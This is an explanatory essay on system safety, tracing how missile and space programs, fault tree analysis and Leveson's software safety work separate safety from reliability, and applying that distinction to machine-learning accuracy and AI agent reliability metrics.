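# Safety as a property of the whole system: from missile programs and the Therac-25 to machine learning

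## How do safety, reliability and accuracy differ?

System safety is a branch of engineering concerned with finding the ways a whole system could cause harm and eliminating or controlling them. It developed in the American missile programs of the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1980s the computer scientist Nancy Leveson extended it to software, as computers were beginning to control machines that could kill people. One of these was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software contributed to fatal overdoses. Leveson argued that making software reliable does not automatically make the machine it controls safe.

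Machine learning has revived the question of how safety, reliability and accuracy differ. Developers usually judge a trained model by how often it gives the right answer on a test. Whether a high score is a sign that the product built around the model is safe depends first on what these three terms mean, though people can easily assume that it is.

### Mishaps and failures

An accident, or mishap, is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or another loss that matters. The definition is deliberately broad, so it includes the crash of an empty spacecraft and the poisoning of a river. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to an accident when combined with bad enough outside conditions. A train moving with its doors open is in a hazardous state whether or not a passenger is leaning on them. Safety engineers focus on hazards because they can change how the doors work but can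 do very little about where passengers lean.

Safety is freedom from accidents to a degree that people have agreed to accept. By this definition, a train can be safe even if it never reaches its destination.

Reliability is the probability that something performs its intended function for a given time under given conditions. For software, the requirements state the intended function, and testers check the program against them. A failure is a departure from the requirements, so behavior that no requirement covers cannot count as a failure. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes worked as designed, so the collision does not count against their reliability.

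Leveson's 1986 survey, *Software Safety: Why, What, and How*, distinguishes reliability requirements, which aim at operation free of failures, from safety requirements, which aim at operation free of mishaps. Some failures hurt people, but many are harmless nuisances. Mishaps can also happen without any failure, as in the late braking example.

Reliability can be measured for a single component, but safety depends on the whole system. A component is one part of a system, such as a valve, a program, a trained model or a human operator. The system is the software together with the equipment, people, procedures and surroundings it works with. Leveson illustrates the difference with a valve in *An Introduction to System Safety*, an article for NASA's magazine *ASK*. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench by counting how often it meets its specification. But calling the valve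 "safe" without saying where it will be used is, in Leveson's word, meaningless. A valve that closes when the power goes out is good on a fuel line but could be disastrous on a cooling line. Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the relations among the parts and can't be found by inspecting any one of them.

A later column by Leveson in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, makes the same point with the example of a gun. Firing it away from oneself in an empty desert is safer than doing the same in a crowded shopping mall, though the gun, its reliability and the pull on the trigger are the same. The column allows that a component can have hazards of its own. A valve's sharp edges may cut a mechanic, for example, but inspecting them doesn't help anyone assess the risk of a radiation release.

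### One without the other

The simplest case of safety without reliability is a machine that never starts. A factory press that never runs has a reliability of zero, but it will not crush anyone's hand. This holds only when standing still is harmless, which it is not for a ventilator or for an aircraft engine at altitude. Where a harmless resting state does exist, engineers use fail-safe design, which means building the system so that a breakdown leaves it in that state. If a railway signal turns red when it loses power, frequent breakdowns will make trains late but will not cause collisions.

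With munitions, by contrast, a designer who improves reliability usually gives up some safety, and vice versa. A munition's function is to explode on command, so a more reliable one is more certain to fire when commanded. The hazard to the people who store, load and carry it is that it fires at some other time. *Engineering a Safer World* observes that the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make the weapon less likely to go off when its owner wants it to.

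Making a component more reliable can make its failures more harmful. Suppose an engineer strengthens a pressure tank, so that the pressure needed to burst it rises relative to its normal working pressure. The tank will rupture less often, so it is more reliable, but when it does rupture, the pressure inside is higher and the blast does more damage. Whether the stronger tank is more dangerous on balance depends on how much rarer and how much worse the ruptures become, so counting ruptures isn't enough to determine which tank is safer.

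Even a system that works reliably as a whole can be unsafe. The standard example is a chemical plant, which may turn out its product on schedule for years while leaking toxins into the surrounding town. *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes requirements from constraints, which people usually treat as the same. Requirements, in this narrower sense, come from the mission, the reason the plant exists. Constraints limit the acceptable ways of carrying out that mission. The leaking plant fulfils its mission but violates the constraint that it must not poison its neighbours. Constraints can also conflict with each other. The doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

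The distinction between reliability and safety also applies to people, who are components of the system. An operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable by definition. Ignoring it sometimes causes an accident, but sometimes prevents one because the procedure was wrong for the circumstances, and the operator is then praised for good judgment.

### What a model's score measures

A trained model is a program that developers produce by running a learning procedure on many examples, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until the outputs fit the examples well. The finished model takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, a score, a forecast or, for a language model, text.

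The most common measure of a model is accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct on a chosen set of test cases. Suppose a model flags cracked metal parts in photographs, and its developers test it on 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a cracked part.

| | Model flags the part | Model passes the part |
|---|---|---|
| Part is cracked | 80 | 20 |
| Part is sound | 40 | 860 |

The model is right about 940 of 1,000 parts, an accuracy of 94%. The 40 sound parts it flagged are false positives, or false alarms, and the 20 cracked parts it passed are false negatives, or misses. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, though they are rarely equally bad. It can also be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. Here, a program that passed every part without inspecting it would score 90%.

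Many models produce a number, such as a crack score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a part is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more cracks but raises more false alarms. If the developers try every threshold and plot the share of cracks detected against the share of sound parts wrongly flagged, they get a curve. The setting in the table is one point on it, with 80% of cracks detected and about 4% of sound parts flagged. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen cracked part a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, counting a tie as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. The AUC measures how well a model ranks cases across all thresholds, so a factory can't tell from it how many cracks the model will miss at the threshold it has chosen.

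These numbers describe one component on one test set. They don't show whether anyone looks at the flagged parts, or whether a missed part ends up in a garden chair or an aircraft wing. They also depend on the answer key. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the US standards agency is now revising, adopts a definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values, or to the values that people accept as true. Accepted values can be wrong. One widely used test for AI customer-service agents had 50 airline tasks, and a later check found errors in 24 of them, some in the answer key. When researchers kept only the other 26, the same models scored markedly higher. NIST asks developers to pair any accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use. The same document defines "reliable" and "safe" separately. A reliable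 system performs as required without failure, while a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment.

Accuracy also differs from reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that an average score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, measures a system's capability, while a claim about reliability requires a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. They also point out that the model is only part of the deployed system, which also includes data, other software, stored memory and human supervisors.

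The difference between accuracy and reliability can be measured. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve measures to study agents, which are AI models set up to take many steps towards a goal with the help of tools. One measure is consistency from run to run. An agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. This is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate. The first always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The second solves every task 80% of the time, so its consistency is 0.36. Their accuracy scores would not show this difference, which matters because a user could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, while the second might fail at any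 task.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 customer-service tasks and on 165 tasks that involved web browsing and handling files. Accuracy rose steeply over the period. The overall reliability score improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the others, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The exact size of the gap between the gains in accuracy and reliability is very uncertain, because the study used only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks. But the results are enough to show that accuracy and reliability are different quantities, since one can improve much faster than the other.

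The study leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging it with measures of consistency would make rare catastrophes even harder to see. The safety score already obscures them, because it is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach. An agent that commits a maximally severe breach in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a breach a quarter as severe in 4% of tasks.

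### A strong claim and a modest one

Leveson's argument has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, *Engineering a Safer World* replaces the old assumption with the claim that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." In other words, an unreliable system can still avoid accidents, and a reliable one can still have them. These are claims about what is possible, so one sound example of each would establish them, and neither claim covers how often such cases occur.

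Leveson's claim that safety does not require reliability is more contentious. NIST treats being "valid and reliable" as necessary for an AI system to be trustworthy, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for deployment. Neither statement directly contradicts Leveson, because trustworthiness and fitness for use involve more than safety. For example, a product that never works is not worth deploying, even if it is harmless.

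The disagreement is also partly about words. Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools. By that definition, the polluting chemical plant is not reliable, and "reliable but unsafe" is nearly a contradiction. But somebody must then think of each harm beforehand and add it to the list of failures. Leveson defines failure more narrowly, in terms of the requirements as they actually stand, so we can still ask what happens when those requirements omit a harm.

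The weaker claim is that fixing broken parts prevents some accidents, but measuring a system's reliability does not measure its safety. The column in Communications of the ACM lists the belief that a reliability assessment can act as a proxy for a safety assessment among the common misconceptions about software. Unlike the strong claim, this one does not depend on a single example. Reliability can be a good proxy in one kind of system and useless in another, depending on how many of the accidents there begin with something failing. For AI, the usual proxy is accuracy, which is even further removed from safety because it may not track reliability either.

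## Why did missile and space programs begin to treat safety as a property of the whole system?

Before the 1940s, aircraft makers learned much of what they knew about safety from crashes. They designed an aircraft as well as they could, flew it until something went wrong, fixed the cause and flew it again. Engineers called this "fly-fix-fly". The method works only if the first accident is tolerable, and according to the textbook chapter *The History of System Safety*, it worked best with low, slow aircraft.

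After the Second World War, some engineers wanted to look for dangers before anyone flew. *The Maturing of Safety Into an Engineering Discipline* (Wickham and Moore, 1968) lists among its sources a paper that A. L. Wood gave in New York in January 1946, on how an aircraft manufacturer should organize a safety program, and W. J. Stieglitz's February 1948 article "Engineering for Safety". *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) summarizes the argument that engineers must design safety into an aircraft just as they design in performance and stability. The phrase "system safety" may have first appeared in a paper that C. O. Miller gave in 1954 at a seminar of the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation research group.

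The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them, including 3,822 pilots. Investigators blamed the pilots for most of these losses, which may often have been fair but gave designers very little to fix.

### Missiles without pilots

The Air Force's first intercontinental missiles, Atlas and Titan, had no pilots, so no one could blame accidents on pilot error. The missiles burned liquid propellants that were toxic, corrosive and explosive, and crews had to handle liquids as cold as −320°F and gases at 6,000 pounds per square inch. The Air Force built them and their launch sites while it was still testing the design and training the crews, an approach known as concurrency. It expected to pay for many later modifications but considered that a low price for the time saved.

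Nobody on these projects was specifically assigned to safety. Leveson writes that each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem. Many problems arose at the interfaces between parts and went unnoticed until it was too late. But Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the same programs with the birth of true systems engineering, in which a single group controlled the design of each missile together with its ground equipment. The two accounts are compatible, since a group can manage a whole design for performance and schedule without anyone searching it for hazards.

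Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing. The missiles rarely launched successfully. Leveson attributes the failed launches to inadequate requirements, single faults that could stop a launch, construction errors, skipped steps in procedures, and managers who pressed on despite warning signs because they were behind schedule. Bench tests of individual parts would have caught few of these problems. Repairing the whole fleet would have cost so much that the Air Force retired it and sped up its replacement, Minuteman. Leveson gives safety as the main reason the fleet was retired.

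### Why Minuteman's contract covered safety

Minuteman was the first weapon with a formal system safety program written into its contracts. Officials were worried about Minuteman before Atlas F entered service in 1962, so their concern did not begin with the Atlas F explosions. In 1961 the Secretary of the Air Force asked a committee under the engineer James Fletcher to study Minuteman. The Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) dates from September of that year, before any Minuteman stood on alert.

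The committee's main concern was automation. About 1,000 wires ran from each launch control center into a network that joined a squadron of 50 missiles, and the same cables carried maintenance checks, status reports, safety commands and firing commands. The committee compared the arrangement to one big digital computer operating 50 missiles. It thought that the ways the system could fail were almost impossible to analyze, and that a mistake could launch all 50 missiles at once.

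The Pentagon's rules on nuclear safety, issued in June 1960, applied mostly to people handling warheads. They required only one safety study more than ninety days before a system went into operation. Ninety days may be enough to change a procedure, but changing a machine takes much longer, and the committee estimated that most of these studies needed about three years' lead time. It also believed that the Air Force could have included all the suggested safety features when it conceived the system, two or three years earlier. This is a good argument for putting safety in the contract, because a contractor who has to consider hazards from the start can still remove them cheaply.

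The contract for a later version of the missile required an analysis of the probability of an inadvertent launch, which nobody had ordered, and of a faulty launch, in which an armed warhead landed outside its intended area. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written in 1963, divided the work among seven companies. Each analyzed the equipment it supplied, and an integrating contractor combined the results and dealt with problems at the interfaces. The companies met every month. On Atlas, by contrast, no one had the specific job of looking for dangers that crossed from one company's equipment into another's.

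### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories with developing the technique around 1961 to evaluate Minuteman's launch controls. Boeing's plan credits a Bell study of September 1962 and reprints parts of it.

Bell's engineers introduced the idea with a household water heater. The unwanted event is a burst tank, which happens only if the relief valve fails to open and the gas keeps burning. The gas keeps burning if the temperature sensor or the controller fails, or if the gas valve fails to close. A fault tree uses an AND gate to join causes that must all be present, and an OR gate where any one cause is enough.

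One branch of Bell's tree for inadvertent launch, simplified, has the same shape. The missile's first stage ignites if both of these are true (AND):

- The electronics send a false firing signal to the igniter.
- The igniter is armed, because at least one of these is true (OR):
  - The electronics send a false arming signal.
  - The arming device has failed in the armed position.
  - A relay in the arming circuit has failed closed.

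The numbers in the following calculations are invented. Suppose that over ten years the probability of a false firing signal is 0.001, and the probabilities of the three arming faults are 0.002, 0.003 and 0.005. If the faults are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, the probability of at least one arming fault is

1 − (1 − 0.002)(1 − 0.003)(1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.00997.

Adding the three probabilities gives 0.010, which only slightly overestimates the risk, so analysts usually add at an OR gate. At an AND gate they multiply, which gives 0.001 × 0.010 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, for each missile. For a squadron of 50 missiles, the probability is 50 times as high, or 1 in 2,000.

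The multiplication is valid only if the two sides of the AND gate are independent. Suppose a stray voltage with a probability of 0.0001 could both arm the igniter and fire it. The true probability of ignition is now about 0.0001 + 0.00001, or 0.00011. An analyst who adds the stray voltage to each side and then multiplies gets 0.0011 × 0.0101, or about 0.000011, which is ten times too low. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. Boeing's plan proves that shared causes at an AND gate always make the result too low. It also explains how to simplify the equation so that each cause appears only once, but this corrects only for shared causes that someone has included in the diagram.

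Time matters too. The calculation above treats a fault as lasting until the ten years are over, whereas crews repair the faults they find. Boeing therefore gave each fault a rate λ, the number of times it occurs per hour, and a duration τ, the number of hours before someone corrects it or shuts the equipment down. Two independent faults then overlap at a rate of

λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂).

Suppose each of two faults occurs once in 100,000 hours on average. If crews correct both within 48 hours, the plan's figure for faults that normal maintenance detects, the chance that they overlap at some point in ten years is about 1 in 1,200. If each fault goes unnoticed for a year, the chance is about 1 in 7. The parts are equally reliable in both cases, but in the second their failures go unnoticed for much longer. Bell's engineers therefore drew a separate tree for the system that reported each missile's status.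 A fault in that system could not launch anything, but it could hide another fault for a long time.

### What the tree left out

The ground rules in Boeing's plan require analysts to assume that failures occur "in a random manner" and to start from "the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated." The plan defines a fault as a malfunction from any cause except human intervention.

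These rules made the arithmetic possible, but they excluded human errors, such as a technician connecting the wrong cable or an officer misreading an order. Design errors also fit badly, because they are not random. If the designers have overlooked some combination of signals, all 50 missiles have the flaw from the first day, and it will appear whenever that combination occurs. Drawing the tree may help an engineer notice such a flaw, but nobody can assign a failure rate to a flaw that no one has noticed. Of the causes Leveson lists for the failed Atlas F launches, only the single faults fit the rules well. The maker of the Therac-25 later drew up a fault tree with a similar gap.

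The people involved knew that the numbers were weak. Bell's study warned that readers tend to trust such figures once they exist, "forgetting their shaky foundations." A year earlier, the Fletcher committee had gone further. It thought the official probabilities of accidental launch were so small that the chance of having missed the worst mode of failure was probably much higher, and wrote that "probabilities that small have very little meaning." It also objected to treating human actions as independent, noting that aircraft hijackings come in spurts.

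Bell's engineers still thought the figures useful for finding the critical parts of the system. Under Boeing's plan, contractors were to identify the failures that contributed too much to the total and recommend changes. This is a sounder use of a fault tree than quoting the total, because an engineer who sees that one relay accounts for half of the calculated risk can replace it without trusting that the calculated risk is accurate.

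Other parts of the Minuteman effort did deal with people. The committee wanted specialists to study how launch crews would respond to confinement and repeated false alarms, and it recommended a barrier so that the two officers in a control center could not see each other during a launch. It also worried about boredom, because launch officers would spend years with nothing to do.

### From missiles to every military contract

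In 1962 the Air Force set out its system safety requirements for ballistic missiles in an exhibit, a document it could attach to a contract. A general specification for other Air Force systems followed in 1963. The Army and Navy adopted similar programs, the Army because it was losing many people in helicopter accidents. In 1966 the Department of Defense required a system safety program in every contract to develop or modify a system. In 1969 it issued a common standard, MIL-STD-882, which Document Center's *MIL-STD-882* dates to 15 July.

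These programs required contractors to identify hazards and remove or control them, from the first concept to disposal. In Leveson's order of preference, engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard from the design. If they can't, they should make it occur less often, then keep it from leading to an accident, and only as a last resort limit the damage. In a water heater, leaving the tank open to the air eliminates the hazard because pressure cannot build up. A better thermostat makes overheating rarer, a relief valve keeps overheating from bursting the tank, and a thick wall protects people in the next room. Eliminating the hazard is usually cheap only while the heater is still being designed. Leveson estimates that in the early stages of design, engineers make 70 to 90% of the decisions that affect safety.

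The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) replaced the original standard. A 1984 edition added the first tasks for software, and another edition followed in 1993. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) covered public property and the environment as well as people and weapons. The current edition, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012.

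It is hard to show how many accidents all this prevented. Leveson's most striking figures are for US Navy submarines. The Navy used to lose one in peacetime every two or three years. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program to prevent uncontrolled flooding, and it lost no submarine in the program over the next 57 years. Submarines also improved in other ways over that time, so we can't credit the program with all of the improvement, but the change is too large to dismiss.

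### Apollo 1

NASA adopted system safety after a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts during a ground test at Cape Kennedy in January 1967. Until then, its safety work had concentrated on preventing workplace injuries. After the fire, the agency commissioned General Electric and others to write new safety policies, and hired Jerome Lederer to run safety for crewed spaceflight and later for all of NASA.

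Lederer had worked as an engineer for aviation insurers. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, he and the pilot Gloria Heath organized a committee called Engineering for Safety in the 1940s. He modeled much of NASA's program on the Air Force's, and many of the same companies and engineers worked on both. But his idea of the system was much wider than that in Boeing's ground rules. In 1968 he wrote that system safety also involved the motivation of designers and production workers, the attitudes of top management, the effect of the law on accident investigations, and public sentiment. These factors have no failure rates, but each can affect whether an engineer who sees a problem reports it and whether a manager then delays the launch.

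Leveson writes that reliability engineering replaced many of NASA's system safety practices after the agency went years without a major new crewed spacecraft. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA also hired safety engineers from the nuclear industry, who relied more on calculating the probability of an accident.

### The standard in 2026

The Pentagon has been reviewing MIL-STD-882E since 2021. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt one from outside the government. A limited change in September 2023 added material on avoiding harm to civilians. Any full revision would become MIL-STD-882F, which was not yet in general use when the Department of the Air Force (2026) relied on MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026.

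AI is one reason for the review, and the Pentagon's chief AI office is part of the working group. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people who manage military purchases, programs must already assess the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons. When the review began, however, the standard had no guidance for doing this with machine learning. Fault tree analysis depends on parts that fail in known ways at known rates, but a trained model may mistake a bus for a missile launcher even though no part is broken.

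## How was system safety extended to software in the 1980s?

Until about 1980, engineers mostly kept computers away from controls that could kill people. Leveson (1986), in *Building safe software*, attributed this to a natural reluctance to add something complex and unfamiliar to aircraft, weapons and nuclear plants. By the middle of the decade, the advantages of computers were outweighing this reluctance, and programs were taking over the work of hardware safety devices such as interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous action unless set conditions hold. A microwave oven's interlock, for example, breaks the circuit when the door opens, so the oven cannot heat. Leveson (1987), in *Software Safety*, a course outline for software engineers, warned that replacing interlocks with a program makes a system less safe unless the program contains something equivalent.

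### Why the hardware methods broke down

The fault trees that engineers drew for missiles dealt with parts that break at random, and were poorly suited to design errors. Software does not wear out, and Ippolito and Wallace (1995) observe in *A Study on Hazard Analysis in High Integrity Software Standards and Guidelines* that it is subject only to design faults.

How often software fails depends on where it is used. NASA's guide to software fault trees gives the example of American air traffic control software that had been very reliable in the United States. When controllers tried to adapt it for Britain, the map folded in half at the Greenwich meridian because the program did not handle both east and west longitudes. Nothing in the program had broken, and a failure rate measured in the United States could have been accurate but still useless in Britain.

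Engineers had also relied on backup parts. Two relays seldom stick at the same moment, so a designer can add a second in case the first fails. But adding more computers that run the same program does not protect against an error in that program, because they will all make the same mistake together, which is called a common-cause failure.

Testing cannot find every flaw either, because a program has too many possible states. Suppose a controller reads three sensors, each giving a 16-bit number. The readings can combine in 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, ways. At a million tests per second, trying each combination once would take about nine years. If the controller's output also depends on the previous set of readings, the number of cases is squared, and the tests would take about 2.5 quadrillion years.

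### First attempts

The Air Force had started on the problem in the 1970s. In 1977, its Space and Missile Systems Organization (SAMSO) issued its contractors a standard, SAMSO-STD-68-8B, titled *Methodology for System Safety Analysis*. The standard required them to analyze, during design, any software with a direct connection to the operational weapon. Analysts had to treat the program and its computer as a single unit. For each function, they had to work out which modes the program could branch into, and which commands it could send or which monitoring it could lose at the wrong time. They also had to assume that the computer might make one "illegal skip", a jump that the program did not call for, at any moment. Such a skip could bypass the check that guards a firing command.

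An illegal skip is a machine fault, and allowing for exactly one was a habit from hardware analysis. But SAMSO also required analysts to follow all the program's legal branches, which gave them a chance of finding a dangerous command in a program that was running exactly as written.

Layton (1980), in *Software System Safety*, a report from the Naval Postgraduate School, stated the principle behind this kind of analysis, that software is a safety problem only when it directs or misdirects hardware. In theory an analyst could search for the commands that might produce each known hardware mishap, but Layton thought this would take too long and cost too much. In its missile example, the report instead listed the acceptable ways for a program to end, such as a successful launch, and treated every other ending as hazardous. One hazardous ending was an aborted launch that was not reported to the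 operator, who might try to use the missile again. The danger here comes from what the operator believes, and Layton acknowledged that cases like this go well beyond the safety of the hardware.

Thomas and Leveson (1981), at the University of California, Irvine, also addressed the transfer of safety methods to software in *Applying existing safety design techniques to software safety*. Two years later, Leveson and Harvey (1983) described a technique for this, software fault tree analysis, in *Analyzing Software Safety*.

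The Department of Defense put software hazard analysis into its contracts before anyone knew how well the techniques worked. It included the analysis in MIL-STD-882B, the March 1984 edition of its system safety standard, and expanded the software tasks in a July 1987 amendment. Ippolito and Wallace list seven tasks: safety testing and separate analyses of the requirements, top-level design, detailed design, code, user interface and any later changes. In *Building safe software*, Leveson doubted that existing procedures could satisfy the standards of the time. Uber (1988) found in *Software System Safety*, a report for NASA, that proven methods were still not available. The 1993 edition of the standard merged the separate software analyses into the analysis of the whole system.

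### Working backwards through a program

Software fault tree analysis extends a hardware fault tree into the program. Engineers build the tree for the whole machine until one of the causes is a software behavior, such as failing to raise an alarm. They then assume the program has behaved this way and work backwards, statement by statement, to find out how it could have happened.

Take an invented program that controls an electric water heater. The hazard is that the heating element is on while the tank holds less than 20 liters. The last statement before the output is:

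```
if level >= 20 then
    element := demand
else
    element := off
end if
```

An if-then-else statement can cause an event in two ways. Either the condition was true and the then-part caused the event, or the condition was false and the else-part caused it. On the tree, this is an OR gate above two AND gates, and the analyst examines each side in turn:

- **The else-part.** The condition was false, and the else-part must have switched the element on. But the else-part only ever switches it off. This is a contradiction, so the branch is impossible and the analyst stops there.
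- **The then-part.** The stored value of `level` was at least 20, and `demand` was on. Both can easily be true. Since the hazard requires less than 20 liters in the tank, the stored value must be wrong. The sensor may have stuck, or the tank may have drained since the last reading.

The second branch leads to a fault in the equipment, which analyzing the code cannot rule out. The engineer can turn it into a run-time check, a test the program performs as it runs. Before switching the element on, the program could confirm that a second sensor agrees and that both readings are less than a second old. If not, it switches the element off and sounds an alarm. Run-time checks take time and computing power, so it is useful to know which ones matter most.

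Other kinds of statement have their own templates. In an example from NASA's guide, slightly simplified, a loop lowers *B* by 1 and raises *Z* by 10 for as long as *B* is greater than *X*, after which the program outputs *Z*. The hazard is an output above 100. If *B* starts above *X*, the loop runs *B* − *X* times, so the hazard occurs exactly when the starting values satisfy

*Z* + 10(*B* − *X*) > 100.

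With *B* = 12, *X* = 4 and *Z* = 30, the output is 110. Computer scientists call such an expression the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand for the event to follow. If the expression can never be true, the hazard can't occur. Otherwise, the programmer knows what to check for before the loop begins.

Proving a program correct uses the same backward reasoning but takes more work, because the analyst must specify the right result in every case. A fault tree leaves out results that are wrong but harmless, so the water heater's program would pass even if the heating element never came on. Leveson reported that the few safety proofs done by then had seemed to need much less effort than proofs of correctness.

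In an early analysis, Leveson and Harvey examined the flight and telemetry program of a University of California spacecraft, about 1,200 lines of code, and found a critical failure scenario that substantial testing had missed. According to NASA, the scenario involved an unexpected environmental condition and could have destroyed the spacecraft. Another analysis covered some 6,000 lines of shutdown software for a Canadian nuclear plant. It found no errors, but the engineers added run-time checks as a result. The analysis took three person-months, compared with 30 person-years for a full verification. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the full verification covered everything the software was supposed to do.

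*Building safe software* acknowledged the technique's limits. The technique lacked experimental evidence that it was practical, and the published examples were two programs of roughly 1,000 lines each. Nobody knew how large a program an analyst could handle. The trees also dealt badly with timing because they are static, and a late command may be as dangerous as a wrong one. Above all, the method depends on the analyst knowing the hazard before drawing the tree. Starting from "system fails" is useless, and the analyst won't draw a tree for a hazard that is missing from the list.

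The probability calculations used in hardware fault trees did not carry over to software. Leveson thought it inappropriate to assign probabilities to the branches of a program, so a software fault tree can show whether an event is possible but not how likely it is.

### Designing for hazards that remain

Leveson did not expect analysis alone to make a system safe, because it is complicated enough to contain mistakes. System safety's order of preference therefore had to apply to program design too. The most effective step was to reduce the amount of code that could do harm, by isolating the few dangerous functions and denying the rest of the program the authority to use them.

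Some of the other suggestions were very specific. A dangerous routine can be written to run only if a variable called a baton carries the "signatures" of the routines that should have run first, which is a software version of an interlock. The pattern of bits that permits a dangerous step should not be all zeros, since a broken circuit can easily produce that pattern. And if a person must approve a computer's command, that person needs some source of information other than the computer. Otherwise a wrong reading could lead to both the command and the approval.

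### Leveson's argument

Leveson drew this work together in a 1986 survey, *Software Safety: Why, What, and How*. The survey begins with the gap between the reliability that designers of dangerous systems wanted and what software could offer. They often wanted software to fail no more than about once in a thousand years. The software of the time was at best orders of magnitude less reliable, and nobody knew how to measure whether a program met that standard. Better programming might make failures less frequent, but it gave no assurance that the next one would be harmless.

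If only a few of the ways a program can fail are catastrophic, engineers can concentrate on preventing those few, even though they can't prevent all the others. *Building safe software* states this condition explicitly. The condition is easiest to meet when the machine has a harmless resting state.

The most distinctive premise is that software can help cause an accident without failing. The survey's main example, from the British chemical safety specialist Trevor Kletz, is a computer that controlled the flow of catalyst into a chemical reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the program should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, when it had just added catalyst and was only beginning to increase the cooling water. It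 sounded the alarm and kept the water flowing at a low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

Freezing the controls gives operators time to think, and the plant could have tolerated this at most moments. But a reaction keeps changing after the catalyst is added, and the people who wrote the rule had apparently not considered that moment. Leveson's (2004) lecture notes, *Software System Safety*, still presented the reactor under the heading "Accident with No Component Failures". A software fault tree might well have exposed the problem, because it starts from the hazard rather than the written requirements. An analyst who asked how the cooling could stay low after the catalyst went in would have reached the freezing rule and found no contradiction that ruled the hazard out.

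The survey's two military cases both involve timing. In one, someone in the cockpit of a B-1A bomber pressed the switch to close the weapons bay door during a test. The door did not move because mechanics had blocked it open to work on it. When they finished and removed the block two hours later, the door closed. Nobody was hurt. The computer had carried out a genuine command, but the requirements did not state how long a command remained valid. Programmers later changed the software to discard commands that the aircraft did not complete within a set time.

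The computer on an F-18 fighter opened the mechanism that held a missile to the wing, then closed it before the missile's rocket had built up enough thrust to get clear. With a burning rocket attached to one wing, the aircraft went violently out of control. Someone had wrongly assumed how long the missile would take to leave, and the program would have passed a test based on that assumption.

Leveson inferred that most of the danger lies in requirements. Three stories can't establish this, although they do show that such accidents happen. For broader evidence, she cited safety engineers who had studied actual mishaps involving computers and concluded that poor design foresight and specification errors were the greatest cause, but she gave no count. She blamed a division of labor in which computer scientists looked after the computer and engineers looked after the machinery, with few people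 responsible for how the two would interact. Under this arrangement, programmers might not know enough about catalysts to question a rule about cooling water.

The last premise is that serious accidents usually have several causes, which meet at the boundaries between parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow had published a similar view in 1984. The accident with the bomber's door required a forgotten command, a mechanical block and the removal of that block. An inspector who examined only the program would not have known about the block.

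From these premises Leveson concluded that safety work on software must start with the hazards of the whole system. Engineers should use these hazards to list what the software must never do, then design and check the software against both that list and its ordinary requirements. The conclusion is sound as far as the hazards are known. If nobody had thought of a gearbox alarm occurring just after the catalyst was added, a separate safety program would have helped only by making somebody look for such hazards.

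### Does safety need its own heading?

A reliability engineer could accept all three cases and still reject the new discipline, arguing that the reactor's requirements were wrong and the remedy is to write better ones. In 1982 the French computer scientists Jean-Claude Laprie and Alain Costes proposed dependability as a broader term for the quality that lets people justifiably rely on a computer's service. It includes both reliability and safety. Grouping them has practical advantages, since the same fault can halt a service or injure someone, and engineers use many of the same techniques to guard against both.

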